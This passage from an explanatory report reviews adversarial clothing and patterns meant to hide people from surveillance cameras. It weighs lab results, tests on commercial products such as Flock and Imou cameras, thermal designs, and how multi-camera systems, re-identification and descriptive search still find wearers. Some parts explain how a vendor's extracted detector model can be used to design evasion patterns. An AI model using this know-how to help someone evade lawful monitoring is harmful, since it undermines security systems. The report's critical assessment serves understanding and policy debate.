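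This remedy is limited because patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect in the digital tests. Using more than that brought no further gain. On a patch 40 cm square, 1,000 regions would each be roughly 1.3 cm across. In the 4K example above, the patch covers about 2,500 pixels at full resolution, enough to show every region. After resizing, it covers about 70, so each pixel mixes about 14 regions. The two patches that the team tested physically had 3,600 and 4,000 regions. They did better than the older patch at most distances between 2 and 9 metres, but that range is short for a street camera.

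Cheng and colleagues had more success at long range because they designed for it. They argue that earlier designers simulated distance badly by only shrinking the pattern. They photographed printed images at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres and used the photographs to fit a model of the air, the camera's blur and its image filters. The model has only 15 adjustable numbers, so 45 training images were enough.

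Accurate simulation also showed that the large shapes that work best at long range may differ from those that work best close up. A detector close to the wearer responds to both the large shapes and the fine texture, but only the large shapes remain visible at a distance. The team therefore designed the large shapes using mainly distant views, then held them nearly fixed while tuning the fine texture using mainly close views.

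The tests used posters of 72 by 50 cm against YOLOv5, at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Without the new methods, the average success rate was 22%. The camera model raised it to 65%, and the separate treatment of large shapes and fine texture raised it to 74%. Making the random colour changes and noise ten times as strong instead lowered the older design's success rate from 22% to 8%. Full outfits reached 76% from the front and back and 61% from the side, compared with 37% and 46% for clothes made with the tiling method of Hu and colleagues. Random patterns and ordinary clothes had almost no effect.

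These results also improve on the rather poor record of printed patterns against unseen detectors. A poster designed on two versions of the Mask R-CNN detector succeeded in 75% to 87% of pictures on five other detectors, including YOLOv8, while a random poster succeeded in 4% to 19%. A better simulation of the camera may have helped, because the pattern then loses less of its strength when it is printed and photographed. However, the comparison used flat posters, which Wu and colleagues found can transfer much better than shirts.

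### Poor pictures also hide people

A pattern that loses most of its detail may still hide a person from a detector that is already unreliable. All the detectors Cheng and colleagues tried became unreliable beyond about 41 metres, even for people not wearing a pattern. According to *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), a person's position and the ambient light change a detector's confidence even without special clothing.

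Distance can help the evader. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on fixed infrastructure, filmed a person walking between 5 and 30 metres from the camera. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even without the adversarial pattern, and the pattern shortened it further. Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector were more reliable at close range and weakened at medium and long range. According to the paper, this is because a distant person covers fewer pixels, which gives the detector less evidence to weigh against the pattern.

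The two effects oppose each other, and which one is stronger depends on the design and the detector. The detector finds the wearer at long range if the pattern stops working before the body becomes hard to recognise. If the body becomes hard to recognise first, the garment may seem to work when an ordinary coat would have done as well. A test at 30 metres or in the dark therefore needs a comparison with someone in ordinary clothes at the same distance. An operator can also remove the evader's advantage at a particular gate or doorway by installing a closer camera.

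### Night mode

Many security cameras switch to a night mode in the dark. They move aside a filter that normally blocks near-infrared light and illuminate the scene with infrared lamps that people can barely see or can't see at all. The picture is grey, and the brightness of each surface depends on how much near-infrared it reflects.

Textile makers generally choose dyes for how they look in visible light. Two dyes that look very different to the eye may reflect near-infrared about equally, and a shirt printed with them would look plain to the camera. Other inks, such as carbon black, could preserve some of the pattern. Carbon black also absorbs near-infrared, so areas printed with it should stay dark. The result probably depends on the dyes and fabric, and buyers seldom know what the printer used.

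None of the studies discussed here measured an adversarial garment in night mode. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses an infrared light source to cause errors in traffic sign recognition, so it provides no evidence about dyes. An evader could test a shirt by filming it in the dark with a cheap security camera. Without such a test, there is little reason to expect a daylight success rate to hold at night.

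### Thermal cameras and clothes for both bands

A thermal camera records the heat surfaces give off. Ink hardly changes the temperature of a shirt, so a printed pattern barely shows up in the image. A pattern for these cameras has to create warm and cold areas, as the coats with squares of insulation do. Some systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one, and two recent designs are meant to defeat both.

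The visible-thermal clothes of May 2026 are a shirt and trousers divided into 25 mm squares. Each square carries either printed colour or aluminium film 0.1 mm thick, which looks different from the fabric to a thermal camera. An earlier design covered the print with special films that cut the light passing through by 30% and made the colours harder to see. Putting the print and film in separate squares avoids this, but each square then works against only one type of camera.

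The researchers filmed the adversarial clothes with an iPhone 13 Pro and a FLIR T560 thermal camera, and extracted 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. Averaged over the detectors, people wearing the clothes went undetected in 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones. People in ordinary clothes went undetected in 0.3% of digital tests and 14% of physical ones. The advantage over ordinary clothes fell from 99 percentage points to 57 because both the adversarial clothes and the detectors performed worse on real images.

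With separate detectors for visible and thermal images, the clothes hid the wearer in 61% of the visible images and 64% of the thermal ones. If either detector can raise an alert, the wearer has to evade both at once, which happens in 26% to 61% of image pairs, depending on how often the two successes coincide. The pattern's squares are fairly coarse, but at 125 pixels per metre each is about three pixels wide, and after the resizing in the earlier example each is only half a pixel wide.

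Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, designed a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches it on. A power bank warms thin silicone pads under the fabric. At about 30°C, a black dye on the surface turns transparent and uncovers a printed pattern, while the warm pads form a second pattern for the thermal camera. The full pattern appears within 50 seconds. The dye needs only gentle heating because it turns transparent at such a low temperature, but hot weather might also reveal the printed pattern when the pads are off.

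The team filmed the shirt at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with the camera of a DJI Matrice 4T drone, in places including a street, a lift and a shopping centre. The team claims a success rate above 80%, but illustrates the physical tests mainly with example frames. In digital tests on visible photographs from one standard collection, the patch succeeded in only 38% to 54% of cases, depending on the detector. A printed version would normally do worse, although the team chose its ten best patches for printing. In digital tests on one collection of infrared images, the thermal patch succeeded in 80% to 89% of cases.

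The shirt worked at viewing angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the printed pattern became too small and blurred to affect the visible-light detector, but the heated shapes still worked on the thermal one. Long and colleagues built those shapes from a few large pads, which have little fine detail for the camera to lose.

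## What happened when garments were tried on commercial cameras?

A convincing test of adversarial clothing would use a camera that shops or police forces run, with its ordinary settings and with software the garment's designer had never examined. Several people would walk past it many times, sometimes in the adversarial garment and sometimes in a control. None of the tests below meets all these conditions. Journalists, vendors and sellers ran most of them, and they seldom state how many attempts they made.

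| Pattern and target | Commercial product? | Had the designer examined the model? | On a real person? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garments from two online sellers, on an Imou home camera | Yes | Probably not | Yes, one | The same person without the garments |
| Cap_able's knitwear, on face recognition from the vendor NtechLab | Yes, but the vendor ran it | No | Yes, on film | None |
| noRecognition's patterns, on a model taken from a Flock Safety camera | Only the model | Yes | No, digital | Solid black clothing |
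| noRecognition's car wrap, on a Flock Safety number plate camera | Yes | Probably | No, a car | The same car without the wrap |
| Simon Weckert's shirt, on a YOLO display | No | Yes | Held up by a reporter | The reporter without the shirt |

### A home camera in Paris

The test closest to real evasion comes from the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The reviewer, a writer in Paris, used a security camera from Imou, a Chinese brand popular with European households, and set its phone app to alert her when it detected a human. She walked past the camera unprotected, then again in each product. The app sent no alert when she wore any of the four items from Yelo Pomelo, an Etsy seller, or any garment from AntiAI Clothing.

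This result is better than the research on printed patterns and unseen detectors would predict, since nothing in the review suggests that either seller tuned its designs to Imou's software. One possible explanation is that a cheap camera runs a small detector. In the digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, the older patch worked almost as well on the smallest YOLOv5 models as on the model it was designed for.

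However, the review doesn't give the number of walks. Suppose that she walked past once in each of Yelo Pomelo's four products, and that the camera had the same chance $p$ of detecting her each time. The chance of four misses in a row is

$$(1-p)^4$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.53. Four walks without an alert therefore can't rule out a camera that would catch the wearer about half the time.

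The comparison is also weak. The unprotected walk shows that the camera could detect her, but she didn't report a walk in an ordinary patterned shirt. Some home cameras also pause between alerts. If hers did, a second walk soon after the first would set off no alert, whatever she wore. The camera did send an alert when she wore a pair of anti-surveillance glasses, so it hadn't stopped working. AntiAI's range includes an $8 medical mask, and if that was among the items that set off no alert, its pattern probably wasn't the reason, because a mask covers so little of the body.

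The reviewer also tested clothes by Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly, but the review gives no separate results for them on the Imou camera. A different program, which estimated her pose from a webcam, still detected her when she wore the garments.

### Two tests of face recognition

The glasses, made by Reflectacles, block, absorb or reflect the infrared light that some cameras use to map a face. They stopped face recognition from working on the reviewer's iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer. Both are commercial systems, but they use infrared light at about arm's length. A street camera in daylight mostly uses visible light, so the result doesn't apply there. The result may be more relevant to a camera in night mode, which the reviewer didn't test.

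Cap_able's knitwear has been tested on commercial face recognition software that the label did not choose. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* describes how the company NtechLab ran its software on Cap_able's own demonstration video. NtechLab reported that the software detected all the faces, and supplied videos of it detecting and recognising people in the clothes.

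NtechLab had an obvious interest in that outcome, and a demonstration video probably shows faces more clearly than a street camera would. The result is still easy to believe, because the knitwear leaves the face uncovered and, as Biometric Update points out, Cap_able had tested it on YOLO, a different kind of algorithm. The videos refute the idea that the clothes defeat face recognition in general, but they don't show whether a commercial person detector would miss the wearer's body. NtechLab offered to help Cap_able with further tests.

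### Thirty-one million digital tests

The largest project of this kind is noRecognition, by the security researcher Bill Swearingen, who sells the garments and so has a financial interest in the results. His Kickstarter campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers a day before it closed, according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *The Camouflage Hoodie*.

Swearingen's software takes pictures of people in plain clothing, replaces only the clothing with a generated pattern, and compares how detection models respond to the two versions. According to Wilmore's *No Recognition* (2026), most of this work was still in simulation in June 2026, and Swearingen hoped to try the patterns in front of real cameras soon. A start-up programme in Kansas City had given him a computer that shortened his planned search from about seven years to three months.

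He presented the project in August at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. By then he had run 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He had tried shirts covered in text and in human faces, but abandoned both for dense geometric noise.

That number measures the size of the search, not how well the garments work. In a very large search, some patterns will do well by luck. If a million patterns each hid the wearer in half of all pictures, and the software tried each one on 20 pictures, the chance that a given pattern would succeed in all 20 would be $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The search would probably produce a pattern or two with a perfect score that really works only half the time. To measure how well the winner works, the designer has to test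 it again on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

Swearingen did this, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand and admiring account on an amateur radio blog. The blog lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. Ten of these 11 models are public, and the other is a person detector from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. rawveg identifies a model that Swearingen examined as flock_yoloV5.tflite, a file on number-plate cameras made by the US company Flock Safety.

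Full-garment patterns evaded the extracted model in 148 of 240 digital trials (61.7%) on people the software had not seen during the design, according to hamradio.my. The same account gives 90% for YOLOv5s, a small public version of YOLOv5. It doesn't specify whether both models were tested on the same patterns. If the figures are comparable, the extracted model, a vendor's own version of YOLOv5, was considerably harder to fool than the public one. In that case, a seller who tests only on the public version could overstate how well a garment works against the vendor's product.

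The 61.7% is also modest for a digital test in which the designer had access to the target model. The detector still found the person in 92 of the 240 trials, even without any loss from printing, creases or a camera lens. However, the project tests several angles and poses and reports the worst result, which should produce lower figures than a test from straight ahead.

Each pattern's score is the percentage of trials in which it hides the person, minus the percentage for solid black clothing of the same size and position. If the pattern hides the person in 65% of trials and black clothing does so in 10%, the score is 55 percentage points. Comparing against black clothing is a better control than many academic studies use, but hamradio.my presents the 61.7% as a raw non-detection rate and doesn't give the rate for black clothing.

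Black clothing is very common, so detectors have presumably learned to recognise people who wear it. Subtracting the result for black clothing therefore removes the effect of covering the body, but not the effect of wearing something loud and unusual. Testing a scrambled version of the same print would separate that effect from the effect of the adversarial pattern itself.

### What the extracted model gives the designer

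The extracted file contains the vendor's trained network, so Swearingen can load it on his own computer, run as many pictures through it as he likes and read the exact score for each, without the vendor seeing his attempts. If he converts the file to a form that supports backpropagation, he can also calculate gradients, as Wu and colleagues did with YOLOv2, and treat the network as a white box instead of a black box.

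A single extracted file may also be enough to create a pattern that works against many cameras. According to Gizmodo's *Trend Alert*, the United States has 130,000 automated plate readers from Flock and its competitors. If Flock installs the same file on a large share of its cameras, a pattern that defeats one of them could defeat the others until the company replaces the file.

In slides that rawveg quotes, Swearingen compares a camera to a parser, a program that turns raw input into structured data. For decades, attackers have broken into databases by typing commands into fields meant for names, because the parser couldn't reliably distinguish commands from data. Similarly, an evader who controls what appears in front of the lens controls the camera's input.

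The comparison with hacking explains why every detector probably has some exploitable input, but an evader has much less control than a hacker, who chooses every character of the input and can repeat it exactly. The evader controls only the pixels that show the clothing, and the imaging chain changes even those before they reach the detector.

The file is also only one part of the product. Other software crops and resizes each picture, sets the score needed for a detection and controls what happens next. Some of the analysis may run on the vendor's servers, using models that outsiders can't extract from a camera. If the camera sends only pictures in which its own detector finds someone, a wearer it misses also avoids the later analysis. But if it detects the wearer in even one frame, the servers may analyse that picture with a larger model that nobody has designed a pattern to fool.

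### A wrapped car

The project's first public test on a real Flock camera used a car. At DEF CON, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, according to TechSpot.

The results in Donut Media's video were more mixed, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera doesn't take and save a photograph if its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score by a little more than 15 points. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows.

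A detection threshold of 0.75 is much easier to evade than the 0.5 that many garment studies use. The pattern on the bodywork still failed to bring the detector's score below 0.75, even though the designer had a model from the same company's cameras.

The covered windows also make it hard to attribute the final success to the pattern. Detectors probably recognise cars partly by their glass and its contrast with the paint, and covering the windows removes those cues whatever the wrap looks like. To show that the pattern mattered, the team would have needed a second run with a plain wrap over the same surfaces. Swearingen uses solid black as a control in his digital tests, but the only comparison in the Carscoops account is the bare car.

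Carscoops adds that the camera uses details such as the wheels and the car's heat. If heat does play a part, whether the camera takes a photograph depends on more than an image detector, and a designer who has only the model file can't simulate the whole process. The account includes no response from Flock.

The result does show what an evader could gain from this kind of product. If Swearingen is right about the threshold, this camera saves no photograph of a car it misses, whereas an ordinary CCTV system keeps video of everyone, including people its software misses. The drawback is that the car is hard to see out of and, as Carscoops remarks, very easy for a human to spot.

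The published results for people in noRecognition patterns are digital, and the one physical result described in these accounts is for a vehicle, so none of this establishes how the clothes perform. A car is rigid, so its pattern doesn't crease, and it has far more surface to print on than a shirt. The obvious missing test is to have someone wear one of the shirts past a camera that runs the extracted person detector. Swearingen has both the garments and the model, so this would be fairly easy to do.

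### A shirt for Kottbusser Tor

Simon Weckert had no way to test his Digital Camouflage shirt on the police cameras that prompted it, at Berlin's Kottbusser Tor. Those cameras feed software that assesses how people behave. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, counts 30 cameras there and dates the start of continuous automated surveillance to late October 2026. Weckert had published the shirt by late August.

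The project's description, *Digital Camouflage* (2026), adds that the manufacturer of the Berlin system is secret. Weckert therefore developed the pattern against YOLO. He photographed and filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but that footage can't show how the police software would respond to the shirt.

YOLO may also be a poor stand-in for the Berlin software. According to *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), that software works with stick figures, which suggests that it analyses the position of the limbs. A pattern that removes YOLO's box around a person won't necessarily stop other software from finding an arm or a leg.

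Another weakness of the demonstration Koebler describes is that he held the shirt in front of himself, so it hung fairly flat and covered his body somewhat as a poster would. In tests by Wu and colleagues, posters fooled one detector that hadn't been used to design the patterns, while shirts did not. The timing of the box's disappearance is good evidence that the shirt made the detector miss him, but he didn't describe trying the same thing with a plain shirt, so it is unknown how much the pattern contributed.

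A reporter for Gizmodo repeated the result on a similar detector that runs in a web browser. The program drew boxes around people walking far in the background but not around the man in front wearing the shirt, so it was not simply failing on the whole picture. But the program may be closely related to YOLO or trained on the same photographs, and the trial seems to have been informal, with no count of attempts. It is slight evidence that the pattern works outside Weckert's own installation, on software that is still very different from a police system.

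Weckert's *Digital Camouflage* says that the shirt is not a tool for evading the police, and that no outsider can verify how a particular government system would react to it. It criticizes the cameras on that basis, because the city is deploying software that the public can't test. That criticism would hold whether or not the shirt worked at Kottbusser Tor.

### What buyers are told

Press coverage omits most of these reservations. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* describes a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems", but the only system it names as a test is YOLO. NDTV's headline, *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*, also makes a claim about AI in general.

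Other labels have published even less evidence. Urban Privacy, founded in Leipzig in 2017, sells clothes with large prints meant to confuse face recognition. In *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, Yaacov (2026) describes the brand's aims and reports experts' caution that how well such clothes work depends on the system and the conditions, but gives no test results for the clothes.

Where tests on commercial systems are missing, people often generalize from one detector to all of them. The trade publication Commercial Integrator noted that Xu and colleagues hadn't tried their T-shirt on Avigilon, a commercial surveillance system, but reasoned that such systems would probably have trouble with it anyway because they all work on the same general principles. The transfer experiments show that this reasoning is unreliable, since even different sizes of YOLOv5 responded very differently to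 the same pattern.

According to Fast Company Middle East, noRecognition promises patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models". But in the same article, its designer, Swearingen, says that he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for one pattern that works on many of them at once. Buyers who don't know which model a camera runs would need such a pattern.

Independent testers would also struggle to check what a particular buyer receives. Each garment carries a pattern generated for one person, so a good result with one hoodie is weak evidence about the next. The size of the print is critical to whether it works, so the same design may perform differently on a small shirt and an extra-large one. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off his website so that camera operators can't train their models on them, but this also keeps them from researchers who might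 test them on a camera.

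## Can other cameras and other cues still find the wearer?

All the tests on commercial products used one camera at a time. Someone who walks across a city centre may pass dozens of cameras, and an operator can combine their recordings. If one camera misses the wearer, the operator may still be able to trace most of the route from the others. How much the operator can trace depends on how the system decides that two sightings show the same person.

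### How systems link sightings

When several cameras cover the same area, software can combine their views before detecting people. *Multiview Detection with Feature Perspective Transformation* (2020) describes a detector that projects information from every camera onto a shared map of the ground, then marks where people are standing. A person hidden behind something in one view may be visible in another, as *Enhanced Multi-View Pedestrian Detection Using Probabilistic Occupancy Volume* (2025) points out. The operator has to calibrate the cameras by measuring each one's position and direction.

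When cameras are too far apart for their views to overlap, the software has to recognise the person again. Re-identification does this from whole-body appearance, without using the face. A neural network turns each cropped picture of a person into a list of numbers, and the software ranks stored crops by how closely their numbers match those of the search picture. The ranking depends heavily on clothing and build.

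Tracking software can use travel time and route to narrow the list of possible matches. If two cameras are 140 metres apart, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 100 seconds to get from one to the other, so the software can ignore a lookalike who appears at the second camera after only 10 seconds.

Attribute search uses a description instead of a picture. The operator chooses features such as "red jacket" and "backpack", or types a sentence, and the software returns images of people who match.

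| Method | What it needs | Effect of a garment that suppresses person boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping views | Calibrated cameras that cover the same ground | Uncertain, because the system doesn't need a box from each camera |
| Re-identification | A crop of the person from at least two cameras | Fails at any camera that misses the wearer in every frame |
| Time and route | Camera positions, accurate clocks and some sightings | Loses the missed sightings, but can bridge the gap between others |
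| Attribute or text search | An index of detected people or of whole frames | Fails if the index holds only detected people |

Re-identification needs only one good crop of the wearer from each camera, so a tracker that loses the wearer for most of the walk may still supply one. An investigator could also draw the bounding box by hand.

### Five cameras

Suppose that a garment gives its wearer a 60% chance of getting past a camera without a single detection, and that the route passes five cameras. If the cameras are independent of one another, the chance of escaping all five is

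$$0.6^5\approx 0.08$$

or about 8%. At least one camera detects the wearer on roughly 12 journeys out of 13.

One sighting shows that somebody was there, but the system needs at least two before it can link them. The chance that exactly one camera detects the wearer is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 26%. The chance of two or more sightings is about 66%, so the garment prevents any link on about a third of journeys.

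Real cameras are not independent, so the true chance of escaping all five could be higher or lower than 8%. If all five run the same model and view the street from similar angles, a pattern that defeats one will probably defeat the rest, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 60%. If the cameras cover different sides of the wearer, so that at least one always gets a view in which the pattern fails, the chance is zero.

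An average also doesn't show how much the camera that is hardest to evade matters. Suppose the chances of escaping five cameras are 90%, 90%, 60%, 50% and 10%. The average is still 60%, but if the cameras are independent, the chance of escaping all five falls to 2.4%. Even if the cameras' misses overlap as much as possible, that chance can't exceed 10%, because the wearer escapes the hardest camera only 10% of the time.

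### When cameras fail together

Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, measured how often one pattern fools several cameras at once. They placed three webcams in a row, 70 cm apart, to imitate the front of a self-driving car, and connected each to its own copy of YOLOv3. The patches, shown on a screen 1 to 2 metres away, were meant to make the detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a car or a person. Hiding someone is a different task, but the way the cameras failed is still informative.

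With an existing design method, 51% of attempts fooled at least one of the three cameras. If the cameras had failed independently and equally often, only about 1% of attempts would have fooled all three. The actual average over the four objects was about 21%, with 48% for "person" patches, 37% for "car" patches, and essentially none for traffic lights and stop signs. Patches tended to fool either every copy of the model or none. The researchers conclude that a multi-camera system "does not inherently offer protection".

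When the team simulated the same patches on a flat billboard seen from random angles, the share of "person" patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3%. Patches designed using three simulated viewpoints held up better.

Surveillance cameras usually stand much further apart than these webcams. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021), Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues used Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian footage from seven cameras with overlapping views. They digitally added a patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues to people in one view, calculated how it would look from the other cameras, and ran YOLOv2 on the resulting images. They did this for two groups of cameras, which viewed people from opposite sides.

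In the first group, the patch reduced the detection rate by 94% in the original view and by 84%, 48% and 47% in the others. In the second group, the reductions were 78%, 58% and 9%. At the camera with the 9% reduction, the detection rate was 23% without the patch and 21% with it. Tarchoun and colleagues write that a patch is "only as strong as the weakest view" against a system that uses every view.

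Even without the patch, the detector found only 8% to 44% of people in this footage, depending on the camera, and the test included no plain patch for comparison. The result is clearer in the team's own photographs of 18 people, where the detector found everyone when they wore no patch. When they wore one, it found 39% of people in the view used for the design, but 92% from 30 degrees to one side. Even after the team added that side view to the design process, the detector found everyone from that angle.

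An attack that fools one model or sensor also often fails against another. The older patch that hid people from small versions of YOLOv5 had little effect on the largest one, so an operator who mixes cameras of different ages may gain some protection by accident. A designer can try to fool several sensors at once, as with the visible-thermal clothes. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes a single patch for both visible and infrared cameras. In its physical tests, the person mostly stood facing the camera at 4 metres. Misplacing the patch by five pixels reduced its success rate by about 18 points, to 55%.

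### Cameras that pool their views

To fool a detector that merges overlapping views, the pattern has to corrupt the combined picture. In later work that Răduţoiu and colleagues summarise, Tarchoun's team found that a patch designed for a single-view detector performed poorly against one such system. It did even worse when fewer of the views contained the patch.

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, designed patches specifically for such a detector. To save computing time, the detector examines only a few points in the picture for each location it assesses. One patch redirects it to points on a second patch, whose pattern makes it err. On the Wildtrack footage, patches covering less than 1% of the picture reduced the detector's accuracy score to zero.

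These attacks were digital, and the researchers had the model's weights. For the two-patch version, an evader would need a stationary patch, for instance on a bag or a tent, as well as a shirt. None of these studies tested real clothing on a multi-view detector, so it is unclear whether a garment could defeat one. A shop or station that already has overlapping cameras could make evasion considerably harder by merging their views.

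### Attacks on re-identification

There is no particular reason to expect a shirt designed to prevent person detection to also confuse re-identification, which matches images of the same person across cameras. If each camera detects the wearer in even one frame, the matching software receives several crops with the same unusual print, which probably makes them easier to match. A pattern can defeat the matching only if it makes the same clothes look different from one camera to the next.

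Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, made the first physical attempt. They photographed each wearer from every camera's position, pasted a candidate pattern onto the clothes and minimised

$$\sum_{i\neq j} f(x_i',x_j')$$

where $x_i'$ and $x_j'$ are pictures of the wearer from cameras $i$ and $j$, and $f$ is the similarity score that the model gives them. A print looks slightly different at each camera because of the angle and the light. The optimiser searches for a print that exaggerates those differences.

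Five people then wore the printed patterns in front of three cameras on campus streets, at 14 positions roughly 5 to 10 metres away. The model normally ranked the right person first in 87.9% of searches, but did so in only 27.1% when people wore the patterns. It never succeeded at four of the positions, but it still succeeded in 80% of searches at one that was almost 9 metres away and 38 degrees to the side. The results for single positions are all multiples of 20%, so each probably reflects one outcome per wearer. A second kind of pattern, which imitates a chosen person, made the model rank that person first in 47.1% of searches.

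The attack requires photographs from each camera's viewpoint and the model's weights. *advPattern* suggests that an evader could secretly place cameras beside the operator's, but few people could do this across a city. The physical test also had no random print as a control.

Su, Li and Gong (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, designed clothes to fool systems that match daytime colour pictures with infrared pictures taken at night. Infrared pictures lack ordinary colour, so these systems rely heavily on edges and outlines. Without access to the target model, the team trained a network to generate a camouflage-style print with misleading edges.

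One test used three wearers and a gallery of 20 people. In ordinary clothes, the right person came first in 70% to 85% of searches and was always among the first five. In the adversarial clothes, the right person never came first and was among the first five in only 5% to 15% of searches. Random guessing would do better, so the print seems to make the system rate pictures of the wearer as less alike, rather than merely making them harder to compare.

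The physical test included one model and no random print as a control, but a digital test provides a partial one. In that test, the model ranked the right person first in 48% of searches without a patch and in 1% with the full method. With a patch generated without edge information, it still did so in 45%, so covering part of the body can't explain the drop. Matching images from two daytime cameras is a different task, since both record the print's colours.

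A newer study, supported by Bedfordshire Police, is entirely digital. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network that produces a new patch in one step, and tested the patches on the model used in the design and on one it had never used. These are the percentages of searches that ranked the right person first:

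| Patch | Known model | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 |
| Random | 98 | 96 |
| Adversarial | 0.9 | 5 |
| Natural-looking adversarial | 9.2 | 87 |

The conspicuous patch transfers well to the unknown model, though both models were trained on the same images. The natural-looking version loses most of its effect on that model, so an evader who wants to look ordinary would gain little from it against a commercial system. Shrinking the patch by a factor of three restored much of the model's accuracy.

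Claudel and colleagues also appear to have added the patch only to the search picture, which resembles comparing a picture of someone in an adversarial shirt today with one of them in a plain shirt yesterday. A system that follows someone through a single afternoon compares pictures that all show the adversarial shirt. Of these three studies, only *advPattern* is clearly designed to defeat that comparison.

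### Searching by description

Veritone, an American video analytics company, sells a product called Track that follows people without using their faces. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. An investigator can specify a person's body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and the software assembles a timeline of that person's movements across video feeds, which can include police body cameras, drones and doorbell cameras.

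Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that Track also works when faces are hidden. Track grew out of academic research on following people in public places. Queen Mary University of London traces Track's technology to a company that Professor Gong founded at the university in 2007 and Veritone bought in 2022. None of the studies discussed here tested an adversarial garment on Track, and MIT Technology Review gives no error rate for it.

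In 2025 Track analysed only recorded video, although Steelberg expected a live version within a year. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026) still describes it as a tool for recorded video that performs no automated identification. Because the video is recorded, an investigator who finds nothing when searching for a patterned shirt has time to search again for the backpack or the shoes.

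Police also search by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that US departments have used Flock's FreeForm search at least hundreds of times to look for people. Their queries included "person wearing orange vest and construction hat" and particular sports shirts, and some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Intel publishes a similar tool for developers, a sample application that searches live camera video from a typed query and can limit the results to a period of time.

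Whether a garment can block such a search depends on how the vendor builds the index. If the software indexes only people its detector has found, a wearer the detector misses won't appear in the results. On a Flock camera, defeating the model that Swearingen extracted might therefore be enough to keep the wearer out of FreeForm results. If the software instead compares the typed description with whole frames, a search could still match the garment's print. It isn't clear from the published descriptions of Track and FreeForm which method they use.

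### Cues that the print leaves alone

An operator can use an uncovered face to link sightings of the same person, even without a watchlist. Intel's *airaTrack* page, updated in June 2026, describes a product that compares faces across ordinary CCTV cameras without needing a photograph enrolled beforehand. The operator can follow an unknown person and try to identify them later.

Software can also still detect the wearer's pose, as a webcam program did when the Mozilla reviewer wore adversarial clothes. Nguyen and colleagues cite gait recognisers that rank the right person first in 80% to 90% of searches on research datasets, and note that a system can use gait and the face together.

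A person's other clothes and belongings can also help investigators find them. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter presents the same profile every day. Changing only the shirt leaves most of that profile intact. Companions can expose the wearer too, and Veritone advertises timelines of a person's "activities and associations". If a friend in ordinary clothes appears on every camera, an investigator can follow the friend and see who is walking with them.

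A Veritone manager told StateScoop (2024) that Track follows people and objects such as vehicles. A car may therefore connect the wearer to a place where they were not trying to hide. A phone also leaves records with its mobile network that no clothing pattern affects. These cues matter especially to protesters, since Veritone lists monitoring public gatherings and protests among Track's uses.

### The garment as a search key

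A loud pattern may make its wearer easier to follow than ordinary clothes would. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people who pass a group of cameras in a day wear black coats, a search for a black coat returns too many people to be useful. But an investigator who notices an adversarial hoodie in one frame can search for something that perhaps only one person is wearing, and use the matches to trace that person's path. This can work even if the live detector missed the wearer, as long as the search uses a different model or a person checks the footage.

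Li and colleagues acknowledge how visible their shirts are, describing the patterns as "almost making a public statement" that the wearer doesn't want to be detected. The problem is worse for noRecognition's patterns because each is unique. Once an investigator has connected one to a name, they can use it to identify the wearer again, much like a number plate.

One possible defence is for many people to wear the same pattern. If 50 people did so in the example above, the search would return all 50. But if one in ten of them has the right height and build, and one in five of those carries a similar bag, only one candidate remains. The wearers would therefore need similar builds and bags as well as the same shirt. Enough people would also have to be willing to wear it. Over half of the 20 students whom Li and colleagues surveyed said they would wear such a shirt, but seven thought the patterns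 not fashionable enough. The defence would not work with one-off patterns unless buyers shared copies.

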